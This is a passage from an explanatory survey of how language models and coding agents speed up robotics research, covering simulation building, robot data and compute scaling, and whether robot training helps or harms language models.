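The simulations contained many errors at first. In the welding simulation, the arc kept heating a loose bracket as if it were still in its old position after it had moved. In a cooking simulation, sauce leaked through the steel wall of a pan. Aggarwal and Welleck had other copies of Opus 5.5 check each simulation. One copy tried to break the simulation using only permitted robot movements. It found a real defect in about three-quarters of the simulations, and the copy that had built the simulation then made repairs.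 Opus 5.5 also judged the simulations' physics better than that of the best earlier simulators in 76% of blind comparisons, but this is weak evidence because the same model had built the simulations.

Aggarwal and Welleck then used one simulation to produce robot demonstrations. Opus 5.5 wrote programs that opened a gift box with two arms, using exact object positions that only the simulator could supply. The researchers trained π0.5 on 1,000 recordings of successful runs, and its success rate on two gift-box tasks rose from 0% to 53%, even though it received only camera images and the robot's joint readings. Opus 5.5 had the same success rate when it controlled the arms directly, but it took about 29 minutes per task, while π0.5 took two. A person who needed two minutes per demonstration would take more than 33 hours to record 1,000. Aggarwal and Welleck tested the trained π0.5 only in simulation.

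### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a language model helps non-roboticists program a robot. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. They first drove the robot with its ordinary controller. Then they had to connect a laptop to its camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor) and write their own program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

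The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, where online instructions were often contradictory or wrong. The team without Claude abandoned the easiest method after reading a false claim about it, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. However, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster. The team with Claude wrote nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

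Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The results for Opus 4.7 are from three trials:

| Measure | Team without Claude | Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
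| Those tasks plus one more | not completed | 264 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | failed | failed | failed |

The comparison between human teams is weak evidence, because one unusually good or unlucky team could explain it. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. Claude's improvement is stronger evidence. Before the first experiment, Opus 4.1 working alone got stuck connecting to the robot, and less than a year later Opus 4.7 did this and more in minutes. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. In Berman and colleagues' tests, newer Claude models also trained better controllers than older ones when they had four hours and a graphics processor.

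Opus 4.7 failed at the most physical part of the job. It could move the robot behind the ball but could not push it gently back to the start, which requires watching how the ball rolls and correcting each push. People with a hand-held controller could do this after some practice.

### Agents that experiment on real robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets coding agents run the whole cycle of training and testing on physical arms. People first provide a few minutes of video showing successes and failures. The agent uses the video to write a program that judges whether an attempt worked, and another that puts the objects back afterwards. For example, the judging program uses two camera views to check whether the strap of a zip tie has passed through the head. The judging program labels results automatically, much as GPT-5's descriptions were used to label movements automatically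 in the Toyota study.

After this set-up, the agents work without people. They read research papers, change the training code, run the robot and study what went wrong. The resulting policies reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, with the robot allowed eight tries per attempt. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of single tries would also reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ is about 0.99. Even so, Xiao and colleagues report that their agents perfected pin insertion faster than a leading method that relies on human help.

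The agents' performance depended on the model and was worse on real robots. In simulation, agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 all learned to push a T-shaped block into place, though Kimi took twice as long. With a real arm, two of the three failed.

Debugging seems to be an important limit on coding agents in robotics. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 28,000 simulated runs by coding agents. Success depended on whether the agent could work out why an attempt had failed, reason about shapes and positions, and restructure the right part of its code. In a typical failure, the agent chose a grasp that made it impossible to put the object down correctly.

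### How much faster a whole project becomes

None of these studies timed a complete robotics project. A large speed-up in engineering may have a small effect on the whole, because a project also involves collecting data and running physical trials. Let f be the share of the time that goes to engineering, k the factor by which engineering becomes faster, and m the factor by which everything else does. Then

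overall speed-up = 1 / (f/k + (1 − f)/m)

Suppose a project takes ten months, of which engineering takes four (invented numbers). If engineering becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, f is 0.4, k is 10 and m is 1. The speed-up is 1 / (0.04 + 0.6), or about 1.6:

| Engineering | Data collection and physical trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 10 months | none |
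| 0.4 months | 6 months | 6.4 months | 1.6 times |
| No time at all | 6 months | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 0.4 months | 3 months | 3.4 months | 2.9 times |
| 0.4 months | 0.6 months | 1 month | 10 times |

Once engineering is ten times faster, making it instantaneous would add almost nothing to the overall speed-up, but halving the physical work would nearly double it. This may explain ameliakmichael's observation that coding agents haven't yet dramatically accelerated robotics, even though they are very useful in neighbouring fields.

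The calculation treats engineering and physical work as separate, but they often aren't. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, so faster models would have shortened the physical trials too. Adding robots sped up learning less than proportionally, partly because the agents spent more time reading about one another's work. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to learn the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. The agents' token use also grew faster than the number of robots.

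### Whether simulation could replace the physical work

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that language models could reduce the amount of physical work needed. If the realistic simulations that ameliakmichael imagines made real data unnecessary, robotics could improve much faster than the current rate of data collection suggests. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to generate simulations and training data, and thinks this might significantly speed up the field.

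In simple cases, engineering by language models already replaces data collection. In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to solve a simulated version of the block-pushing task without demonstrations. The model experimented in a simulator it found online and wrote a program that succeeded every time. The program needed half as many steps as the best policy trained on 200 human demonstrations.

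But this task takes place on a flat surface with one point of contact. ameliakmichael notes that friction is hard to simulate accurately, so laboratories usually add real data when a hand has to manipulate delicate objects. In one of Li and colleagues' other simulators, HARBOR's policy lifted the box every time, but it succeeded in only two of ten attempts on the real robot. The researchers also needed recordings of the real robot to calibrate the simulations, and human feedback and manual engineering to deploy the policies. For now, better simulation can reduce the physical work but not eliminate it.

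## Training methods, data and compute

Robotics has also borrowed the methods AI companies use to train language models. These methods can help a robot even if no language model is used to build or run it. Most of them carry over to robotics, but the data does not.

### The borrowed recipe

Language models and most recent robot policies are transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers. Google introduced the design in 2017. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that since then architecture has mostly mattered less than data and training, and that robot learning is now repeating the history of language models.

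In his account, companies spent 2019 to 2023 training larger models to predict more web text. In 2023 and 2024 they chose the text more carefully and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024 they have added reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding, and this now uses most of the training compute.

Predicting a writer's next word and predicting an operator's next movement are both imitation, so the early history of language model training carries over easily to robotics. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that broad pretraining followed by adaptation to a task has become the default for robot manipulation. Vedder places robotics roughly where language models were in 2023.

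Vedder expects imitation to cause the same problem in robotics as in language models. A language model that only imitates learns to make confident guesses, because a guess usually resembles the right answer more than an admission of ignorance does. A robot policy that only imitates is similarly unreliable. People can watch the robot, correct its mistakes and add the corrections to the training data, but Vedder thinks doing this for every new task is untenable. He wants to build simulations from real recordings, train the policy in them by reinforcement learning, and then return it to the robot.

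That step is harder to apply to robots. Software can restart a maths problem instantly and check the answer, whereas a real robot needs time for each attempt, and a person or machine has to put the objects back. Simulation removes the delay but introduces its own errors, as HARBOR's box-lifting policy showed.

Reinforcement learning also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, therefore measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. As an invented example, suppose one policy succeeds half the time from every position, while another always succeeds from half the positions and never from the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%. With ten attempts, the first policy succeeds at least once from a given position 99.9% of the time, but the second still fails from half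 the positions, so reinforcement learning has no successes to learn from there. In their experiments, pass@k for different values of k peaked at different points in pretraining, so the best policy to use immediately may not be the best one to train further.

Vedder also writes that GPT-6 Astra is skilled with robots because OpenAI pretrained it on first-person video of people and on teleoperation data. He cites Robocurve for this rather than OpenAI, and the source of the skill remains an open question.

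### Learning from one demonstration

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a language model could do in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. GPT-3 averaged about 45% across many language tasks with one example and up to about 65% with around 100, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*.

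That August 2026 report describes a robot policy, GEN-1.5, that does something similar. Its memory holds 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and movements. The researchers put a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into this memory, and the robot then attempted the task. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small updates to the policy's weights, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised this to 83%.

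Generalist AI's model could learn from prompts after pretraining on recordings of physical work, although the company had not trained it to do so. GPT-3 had gained much the same ability after pretraining on text. Generalist AI suggests that physical work may contain natural repetition, which a model can learn to continue, but it hasn't tested this explanation.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, also from August 2026, took the opposite approach and trained a policy specifically to follow demonstrations. During pretraining, a demonstration was the only description of each task, and it could come from a different scene or body, so the policy had to work out the goal instead of copying the motion. S1 then attempted tasks of up to ten minutes that were absent from its training data, such as potting a plant and cooking pancakes. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after the researchers started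 recording a person doing it.

In a controlled comparison, the company also trained two policies on the same data with the same compute and nearly the same architecture, one prompted with a video and the other with a written instruction. With 1,000 hours of data, the text-prompted policy did better on familiar tasks, at 53% against 43%. With 100,000 hours, the video-prompted policy reached 66% on unfamiliar tasks, while the text-prompted policy reached only 9%.

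These figures are averages over the steps of each task, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step, so they don't measure how often S1 finishes a new task alone. If a task had ten independent steps and the robot had one try at each, a 66% chance of success per step would mean finishing the task 1.6% of the time. S1 often tries again after a mistake, so it should do better than that.

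The policy with written instructions needed about 380 training demonstrations of a new task to match S1's performance with one demonstration in its prompt. With 2,000, it reached 86% and outperformed S1. So prompting helps most when demonstrations are scarce, as pretraining did on Cowling's arm.

Both companies were testing their own products, but other research also supports the idea. *Behavior Prompting Policy* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) had already used a single human demonstration as a prompt in June, and *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) extended a policy's memory to about 8,000 time steps in July.

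For S1, Skild AI borrowed the idea of prompting from language models but not the reliance on words, which it found were a poor way to specify an unfamiliar task.

General-purpose language models can learn from demonstrations too, although the evidence is mixed. Astra did worse on RoboDojo when Zhang and colleagues showed it an example. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) found that videos of people helped such models on real robots. Its system first picks out the moments in the video that matter for the task, which may explain why the results differ. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) argues that an agent that may make hundreds of decisions needs to see the right part of a demonstration at the right time.

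### Text was ready and robot data was not

Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds roughly 300 trillion tokens of good text, according to Longterm Wiki. Text was so plentiful that researchers could discard most of it. Vedder notes that one web crawl took up 6.1 terabytes, and removing menus, cookie notices and repeated passages left 750 gigabytes, about an eighth.

Developers have to produce the data they use to train robots. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data, growing by 10,000 hours a week. By the launch of GEN-1 the following April, the company had over half a million hours, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Much of this data comes from people wearing pincers that record their movements, which is faster than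 collecting it by steering a robot. Dyna Robotics pretrained its Dyna-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video of people.

This is smaller than the supply of text, but how much smaller depends on the unit. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) released a collection of 50,000 hours of first-person video at 30 frames per second, with 16 numbers per frame for the position, angle and opening of both hands. The table compares this collection with 300 trillion tokens of text. The last row assumes that an image encoder cuts each frame into 256 patches.

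| Unit | Size of the video collection | How many times larger the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 31 million | 10 million |
| Frames | 5.4 billion | 56,000 |
| Numbers describing movement | 86 billion | 3,500 |
| Image patches | 1.4 trillion | 220 |

None of these units is equivalent to a token. Counting patches greatly overstates how much there is to learn, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical. Counting recordings understates it, because one recording contains much more than one word does. There is much less robot data than language data by any of these measures, but a statement such as "robots have a thousand times less data" means little without a unit.

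The variety of training data matters as well as its volume. Ma and colleagues built two series of training sets from the same 5,000 hours of video. In one, the smaller sets also covered fewer tasks and places, with 62 tasks in the 100-hour set. In the other, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks. Performance rose faster in the series where variety grew with the hours. Both series end at the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper rise implies that performance was worse with 100 narrow hours than with 100 varied ones.

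Skild AI rates teleoperation as the training data closest to the robot's hardware but hardest to scale up, and first-person video as the easiest to scale up but furthest from the hardware. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in first-person video. Their best model predicted the position of the hands almost exactly but got the wrong shape for the paper being folded. Training on more video brought predictions of hand movement close to their limit, but predictions of the effects on objects remained far behind.

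### One per cent of the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the largest robotic manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. It gathered 26 manipulation models that researchers had tested on real robots, fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the largest of their time, and compared it with a similar trend for frontier models. In August 2025, the trends were at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for manipulation models and 2.2 × 10²⁶ for frontier models.

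The 1% figure includes all the compute used to pretrain a model's backbone. Training on robot data alone took far less. The largest such effort that Epoch AI identified, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, used about 10²³ operations, or roughly 0.05% of the frontier trend. The 1% figure is also uncertain. At the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for manipulation models, it would be about 5%. The estimate leaves out models such as Gemini Robotics, whose compute was too hard to estimate, and predates the large training runs of 2026.

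Epoch AI thinks data is the main constraint. Some of the laboratories that build the strongest manipulation models also build much larger language models, so they have the chips and are evidently willing to use them. A company with little robot data gains little from more compute, because the model starts to memorise its training examples. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), for example, the error on new recordings first fell and then rose as training continued on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of data.

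This reading is plausible, but Epoch AI bases it partly on public commentary and private correspondence with experts, and accepts that hardware limits may also matter. Robots have to react quickly, which favours small models however much data there is. Generalist AI disagrees with this reading, and announced in November 2025 that data no longer limits robotics. Its evidence is that its dataset is large and growing, which doesn't show that it is large enough.

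### Scaling laws for robot policies

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, fitted power laws to published experiments on how robots improve with more data:

failure rate = (A / D)^α + E

D is the amount of data, A is a constant, and E is the failure rate that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the failures disappear as data increases. If E is zero, doubling the data multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−α), and halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much data.

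Suppose a robot fails 40% of the time after training on 1,000 hours of data (invented numbers). The median exponent across 131 experiments was 0.217. Doubling the data to 2,000 hours would multiply the failure rate by 0.86 and bring it down to 34.4%. Reaching 20% would take about 24,000 hours. The prediction changes a lot with the exponent:

| Experiments | Exponent | Failure rate after doubling the data | Data needed to halve the failure rate |
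|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, mean | 0.389 | 30.5% | 6 times as much |
| All, mean | 0.276 | 33.0% | 12 times |
| All, median | 0.217 | 34.4% | 24 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks, mean | 0.155 | 35.9% | 88 times |

High reliability is out of reach by this route, because at the median exponent, cutting failures from 40% to 1% would take about 24 billion hours. Companies that report 99% success on particular tasks get there by training further on those tasks. Greater precision also requires more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found, on three manipulation tasks, that the logarithm of the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(P − c), where P is the precision setting and c is a constant for the task, so the data needed grows without limit as P approaches c.

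The exponents are uncertain because many of the experiments had only three data points, and a curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass through three points whether or not the law holds. Sartor and Thompson also restricted their analysis to exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes cases where more data made a robot perform worse.

Recent companies and laboratories have tested much wider ranges of data, though they measure different things. gmagazine reports the exponents for Dyna-2, which Dyna Robotics trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video. Ma and colleagues fitted a straight line to success against the logarithm of the hours, so each doubling adds a fixed number of percentage points:

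| Model and measure | Hours of human video | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-2, error in predicting human movements | 1,000 to 1 million | 1.3% lower |
| Dyna-2, error in predicting movements of unseen robots | 1,000 to 1 million | 4.8% lower |
| Dyna-2, average score on 14 real tasks | 1,000 to 1 million | about 3.3 points higher |
| Open-HumanWAM, simulated tasks in familiar scenes | 100 to 10,000 | 1.3 points higher |
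| Open-HumanWAM, simulated tasks in changed scenes | 100 to 10,000 | 4.8 points higher |

The Dyna-2 scores rose unevenly, from 20% to 28%, 45% and then 53%. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then jumped to 90%, which a smooth curve would not have predicted.

Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. But they compare robots' failure rates with language models' prediction error, and a small drop in prediction error can bring a large gain in success. The two fields look alike when both are measured by prediction error. An early study of language models found an exponent of 0.076 for data, and Dyna-2's exponent on unseen robots is 0.071. The two errors aren't quite the same quantity, so the close match may be a coincidence.

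Prediction error is not a dependable guide to a robot's success. *EgoScale* (2026) found that it closely tracked robot performance for models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. But *Physical AI* concludes that the evidence as a whole doesn't yet establish a reliable link, or any exponent that holds across robots and tasks.

### The same shape at a different pace

If the training methods transfer but the data doesn't, robots should improve along the same kind of curve as language models, at a speed that depends on how fast companies can collect data. Under a power law, cutting the failure rate by the same percentage each year requires multiplying the data by the same factor each year, but a fixed workforce adds only a constant number of hours. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI's 270,000 hours would become 790,000 after a year and 1.31 million after two. With the median exponent,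 the failure rate would fall by 21% in the first year and 10% in the second. To maintain the first year's pace, the company would have to keep increasing its rate of collection, which it says it is doing.

Robotics has so far lagged language models by years. Prompting with one example reached robots about six years after GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's trends, manipulation models in August 2025 used about as much compute as frontier models had almost three years earlier, and compute for both was growing between four- and fivefold a year. Part of the growth in robotics comes from language models, though, because the count includes the language models inside the robot policies.

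The reason language models improve therefore matters for forecasting. A better training method can transfer to robots as soon as roboticists try it, as prompting did once they had enough data. If a language model improves because its developer bought more chips or text, the supply of robot demonstrations stays the same unless the model helps produce them.

The slower pace may not last. Vedder describes robotics as "science rich and data poor", because its researchers already know much of what language researchers had to discover. Robots that learn a task from one video can start work sooner, and Skild AI plans to use the data they record for further pretraining. If data stopped being scarce, companies could quickly apply the methods and chips they already have, and robots might improve faster than language models did at the same stage.

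## What robot training gives back to language models

Robot recordings contain information that text mostly lacks, such as how far a gripper moved and how hard it pressed. If training on this information improved language models, progress would transfer in both directions. So far, there is good evidence that robot training can damage a language model, and very little evidence that it improves one at anything except robot tasks.

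The reason to expect robot training to help language models is the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that a system understands the physical world better if it has acted in it. In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) suspect that models trained only on text make simple mistakes, such as miscounting the objects in a room, because they have never moved around, handled objects or kept track of them.

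A fair test would train the same model on two mixtures of equal size. One would include robot recordings, and the other would replace them with something else, such as ordinary video. The researchers would then compare the models on tests that involve no robot:

gain from robot data = score with robot data − score with the replacement

None of the studies discussed here made this comparison. Most compare a model before and after training, which can't separate the effect of robot data from the effect of extra practice on similar questions.

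### Gato

In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks, including video games, simulated robots, image captions, conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato handles all these tasks as sequences of tokens. There are 32,000 possible tokens for text, and the software rounds each joint reading or motor command to one of 1,024 more.

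Gato scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of its control tasks. It also stacked blocks with unfamiliar shapes about as well as a policy trained only for stacking. Reed and colleagues describe its conversational replies as often superficial or factually incorrect. But control tasks made up 85.3% of the training mixture and plain text only 6.7%, so a small model could hardly have learned to converse well.

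The researchers tested transfer to control by pretraining smaller versions of Gato on text and images alone, then fine-tuning them on four new control tasks. The pretraining helped in a 3D game with natural-looking scenes, made no difference to balancing a pole, and hurt performance on a simulated assembly task. In a boxing game, a network that started from random weights did better than any pretrained one. None of these comparisons shows whether the control data helped Gato with language. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks.

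Gato may also be a weak test of the embodiment hypothesis. It learned to predict text and copy an expert's actions but not to predict the next image, so its training never directly taught it to predict the consequences of those actions. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) have the same limitation.

### PaLM-E

Google's PaLM-E was a much larger attempt. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) joined PaLM, the language model that SayCan used, to an image encoder and trained the combined model on a mixture that was 8.9% robot data. The rest was mostly images with text. PaLM-E writes the next step of a plan, and a separate policy moves the robot.

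The model did much better on robot tasks when it was trained on the full mixture. On two planning tasks with simulated blocks, with only 320 examples of each, a version trained on that robot's data alone succeeded 31% and 33% of the time, while the version trained on the full mixture succeeded 74% and 75%.

Training PaLM-E reduced the language ability of the PaLM models it was built on. On tests of generating text, the 12-billion-parameter version lost 87.3% of the original PaLM score, while the 562-billion-parameter version lost 3.9%. A larger network presumably has more room to learn something new without overwriting what it learned before.

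Robot data alone can't explain this loss, because more than nine-tenths of the training mixture was unrelated to robots and only 0.5% was plain text. Freezing the language model during training prevented the loss, but the frozen version sometimes performed poorly on robot tasks.

The largest PaLM-E set a record on OK-VQA, a test of questions about ordinary photographs that require outside knowledge. It scored 66.1, compared with 64.5 for PaLI, a Google model with no robot training. But PaLI was better on two other image tests, and the models differ in size and design. Measuring what the robot data contributed would require a second PaLM-E trained without it, and the main results include no such model.

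### Experience in a simulated household

Xiang and colleagues tested the embodiment hypothesis more directly, with a household simulator called VirtualHome. A search program found sequences of actions that completed chores, such as setting a table. Simulated people also wandered at random and moved things while the software recorded where every object went. The researchers fine-tuned language models on written exercises made from these records.

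They used two methods to limit forgetting. The first, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the model's earlier training:

L = L_new + λ × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_new is the error on the new exercises, and θ_i* and θ_i are the original and current values of a weight. F_i estimates how important the weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The second method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix W* and learns a small correction to it:

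W = W* + B × A

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If W* is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million weights. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the correction has only 64,000 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% as many.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The last three tests come from bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles by other researchers:

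| Test | Practised in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a place | yes | 30.4 | 67.0 |
| Tracking an object between rooms | yes | 33.9 | 98.7 |
| Choosing an object needed for a chore | no | 77.8 | 85.4 |
| Listing what someone is holding | no | 34.7 | 85.0 |
| Relative positions of shapes | no | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| Combining two facts | no | 40.5 | 26.1 |

GPT-J improved on seven of the eight bAbI puzzles the researchers chose, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, with perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) rising by 2.7%. The puzzle results are the best evidence for the embodiment hypothesis among the early attempts, because the puzzles involve no robot and come from outside the simulator.

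But GPT-J was trained on written stories about people carrying objects between rooms. It processed no images and moved no objects. Many bAbI puzzles are stories of the same kind, and a simple program that keeps a list of objects and rooms could write similar ones without simulating a household. Xiang and colleagues compared different training exercises and protections against forgetting, but the comparisons don't show whether the simulator was necessary.

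### How robot training erases knowledge

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on something new destroys a model's earlier abilities. Researchers measure it in a VLA by asking the original vision-language model (VLM) and the finished policy the same questions about images.

Training a vision-language model (VLM) on robot data can destroy most of its ability to answer questions. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, a robot policy built from a VLM called Prismatic, on 12 sets of questions. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of them, while Prismatic had scored above zero on all 12. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training a Qwen3-VL model only on robot data lowered its score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture.

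These scores are hard to interpret because they are worse than guessing. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score near zero means that the model no longer gives usable answers, though it may still recognise some of the objects.

There is other evidence that models lose knowledge during robot training. *MAPS* (2025) summarises research which found that this training can degrade an image encoder, so that depth maps made from its features lose detail and become nearly uniform. This is some evidence against the embodiment hypothesis, since robot training might be expected to teach a model about depth. The same research found that VLAs often attend to irrelevant parts of the image in unfamiliar situations.

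One cause is that robot data contains very little language. A demonstration may have 500 time steps but usually only one instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that this imbalance makes a policy more likely to ignore language. Training the part that produces movements can also damage the VLM, as it did in π0.

Co-training on ordinary questions about images is the usual remedy for the loss of general ability, but it doesn't always work. In *TwinBrainVLA*, an equal mixture of robot data and image questions did not prevent the loss. Hancock and colleagues found that π0.5, which was co-trained on web data, scored below 10% on seven of their question sets. By contrast, *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) describes a model that matched or slightly beat the original model on general tests after joint training. The model draws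 a path for the robot to follow instead of producing motor commands, which may be a smaller change for a VLM.

Forgetting can also mean losing an earlier robot task while learning a new one. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pretrained VLAs retain earlier tasks well. A VLA could therefore keep a robot skill, such as opening a drawer, even after its backbone has lost the ability to answer questions about drawers.

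### VLM2VLA

Hancock and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by writing robot data as ordinary text. Their method, VLM2VLA, uses LoRA alone, without co-training or an action head. LoRA can change a model only slightly, so it works best when the new data resembles the data the model was already trained on. Before robot training, Google's Gemma 3 model assigned far higher probability to movements written in ordinary language than to movements written with arbitrary tokens.

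The researchers had Gemini 2.5 split recordings from a dataset called BridgeData V2 into short steps and label each one. They then trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to write three things in order: the immediate subtask l, a rough plan m such as "move down and slightly forward", and the movements a as numbers in text. With o for the image and L for the full instruction, the model learns

p(a, m, l | o, L) = p(l | o, L) × p(m | l, o) × p(a | m, l, o)

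For comparison, they trained a second version on the same data with the same method, but replaced the digits in the movements with Gemma's ten least likely tokens. The table shows the scores on all 12 question sets. MME is on a scale of its own, and the others run from 0 to 100:

| Question set | Gemma 3 before | VLM2VLA | Version with arbitrary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
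| MMStar | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| MME | 1,182 | 1,392 | 1,082 |
| OCRBench | 75.0 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| MMBench, English | 76.9 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 74.7 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| DocVQA | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| InfoVQA | 50.4 | 46.2 | 44.8 |
| AI2D | 78.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| ChartQA | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of the original score on every set, far more than OpenVLA did. The version with arbitrary tokens kept almost as much, so LoRA did most to prevent forgetting, as Hancock and colleagues acknowledge.

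The wording made more difference on a real robot arm. In more than 800 trials, OpenVLA did best on the familiar tasks, probably because it had trained on far more robot data, but VLM2VLA was much better when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi. When the researchers asked for the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, compared with 30% for the version with arbitrary tokens. Hancock's *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control* reports success rates near zero for the other policies. So a policy can retain knowledge and still fail to use it when controlling a robot.

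The method is slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each set of movements. It can't rotate the gripper, and it relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each step worked.

### Why preserving an ability isn't improving it

VLM2VLA succeeds at preserving Gemma's existing abilities, though nine of its 12 scores fell and three rose. RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs of everyday scenes, is a natural place to look for anything Gemma learned about the world by acting in it, but that score fell by 7 points. One of the increases was on reading charts, which has no obvious connection to moving a robot arm.

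Even if robot training perfectly preserved the VLM's knowledge, the developer would only end up with the language model they started with. This would help robotics, because the robot could use all of that knowledge, but language models would gain nothing.

Google describes the general ability of its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 model as retained, not increased. ER stands for embodied reasoning, which *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines as the ability to connect objects and spatial concepts to the real world and use them for robotics. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the model combines strong embodied reasoning with general ability, which Google measured on university-level questions with images (MMMU), difficult science questions (GPQA) and programming (Aider Polyglot).

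It also isn't clear how much embodied reasoning depends on robot data. Gemini 2.0 could already control robots by writing code or copying a few examples, without fine-tuning on robot movements. *Robix* (2025) describes another embodied-reasoning model, in which general data improved a robot's reasoning. Most of the model's training data on 3D space came from the corpus of Seed-1.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM, and the developers added more than 6 million general examples with images, including science and maths problems.

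### Questions made from robot recordings

The most direct recent attempts turn robot recordings into questions for a VLM. *Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie et al., 2025) uses the robot's own sensors to work out the answers. For example, if the gripper has closed and the force sensor registers contact, software can write a question about whether the grasp is stable, and no one has to label the picture.

They fine-tuned LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM, on 50,000 of these questions. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 80% on whether the robot could reach an object, and from 48% to 68% on whether a task had succeeded. But on the direction from the gripper to an object, every model they tested, including the fine-tuned one, scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five answers, while a person scored 60%. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the gains may be specific to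 its robots and wording.

Anupam, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReason*, also used an outside test. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B to put three video frames in order, or to rank three objects by distance or from left to right. Each kind of training used about 8,900 examples from robot recordings. SAT is a general test of spatial reasoning, on which the original model scored 70.7%:

| Practised task | Score on that task before | After | SAT after |
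|---|---|---|---|
| Order of frames | 18.0% | 50.7% | 70.7% |
| Distance from the camera | 22.3% | 31.7% | 68.7% |
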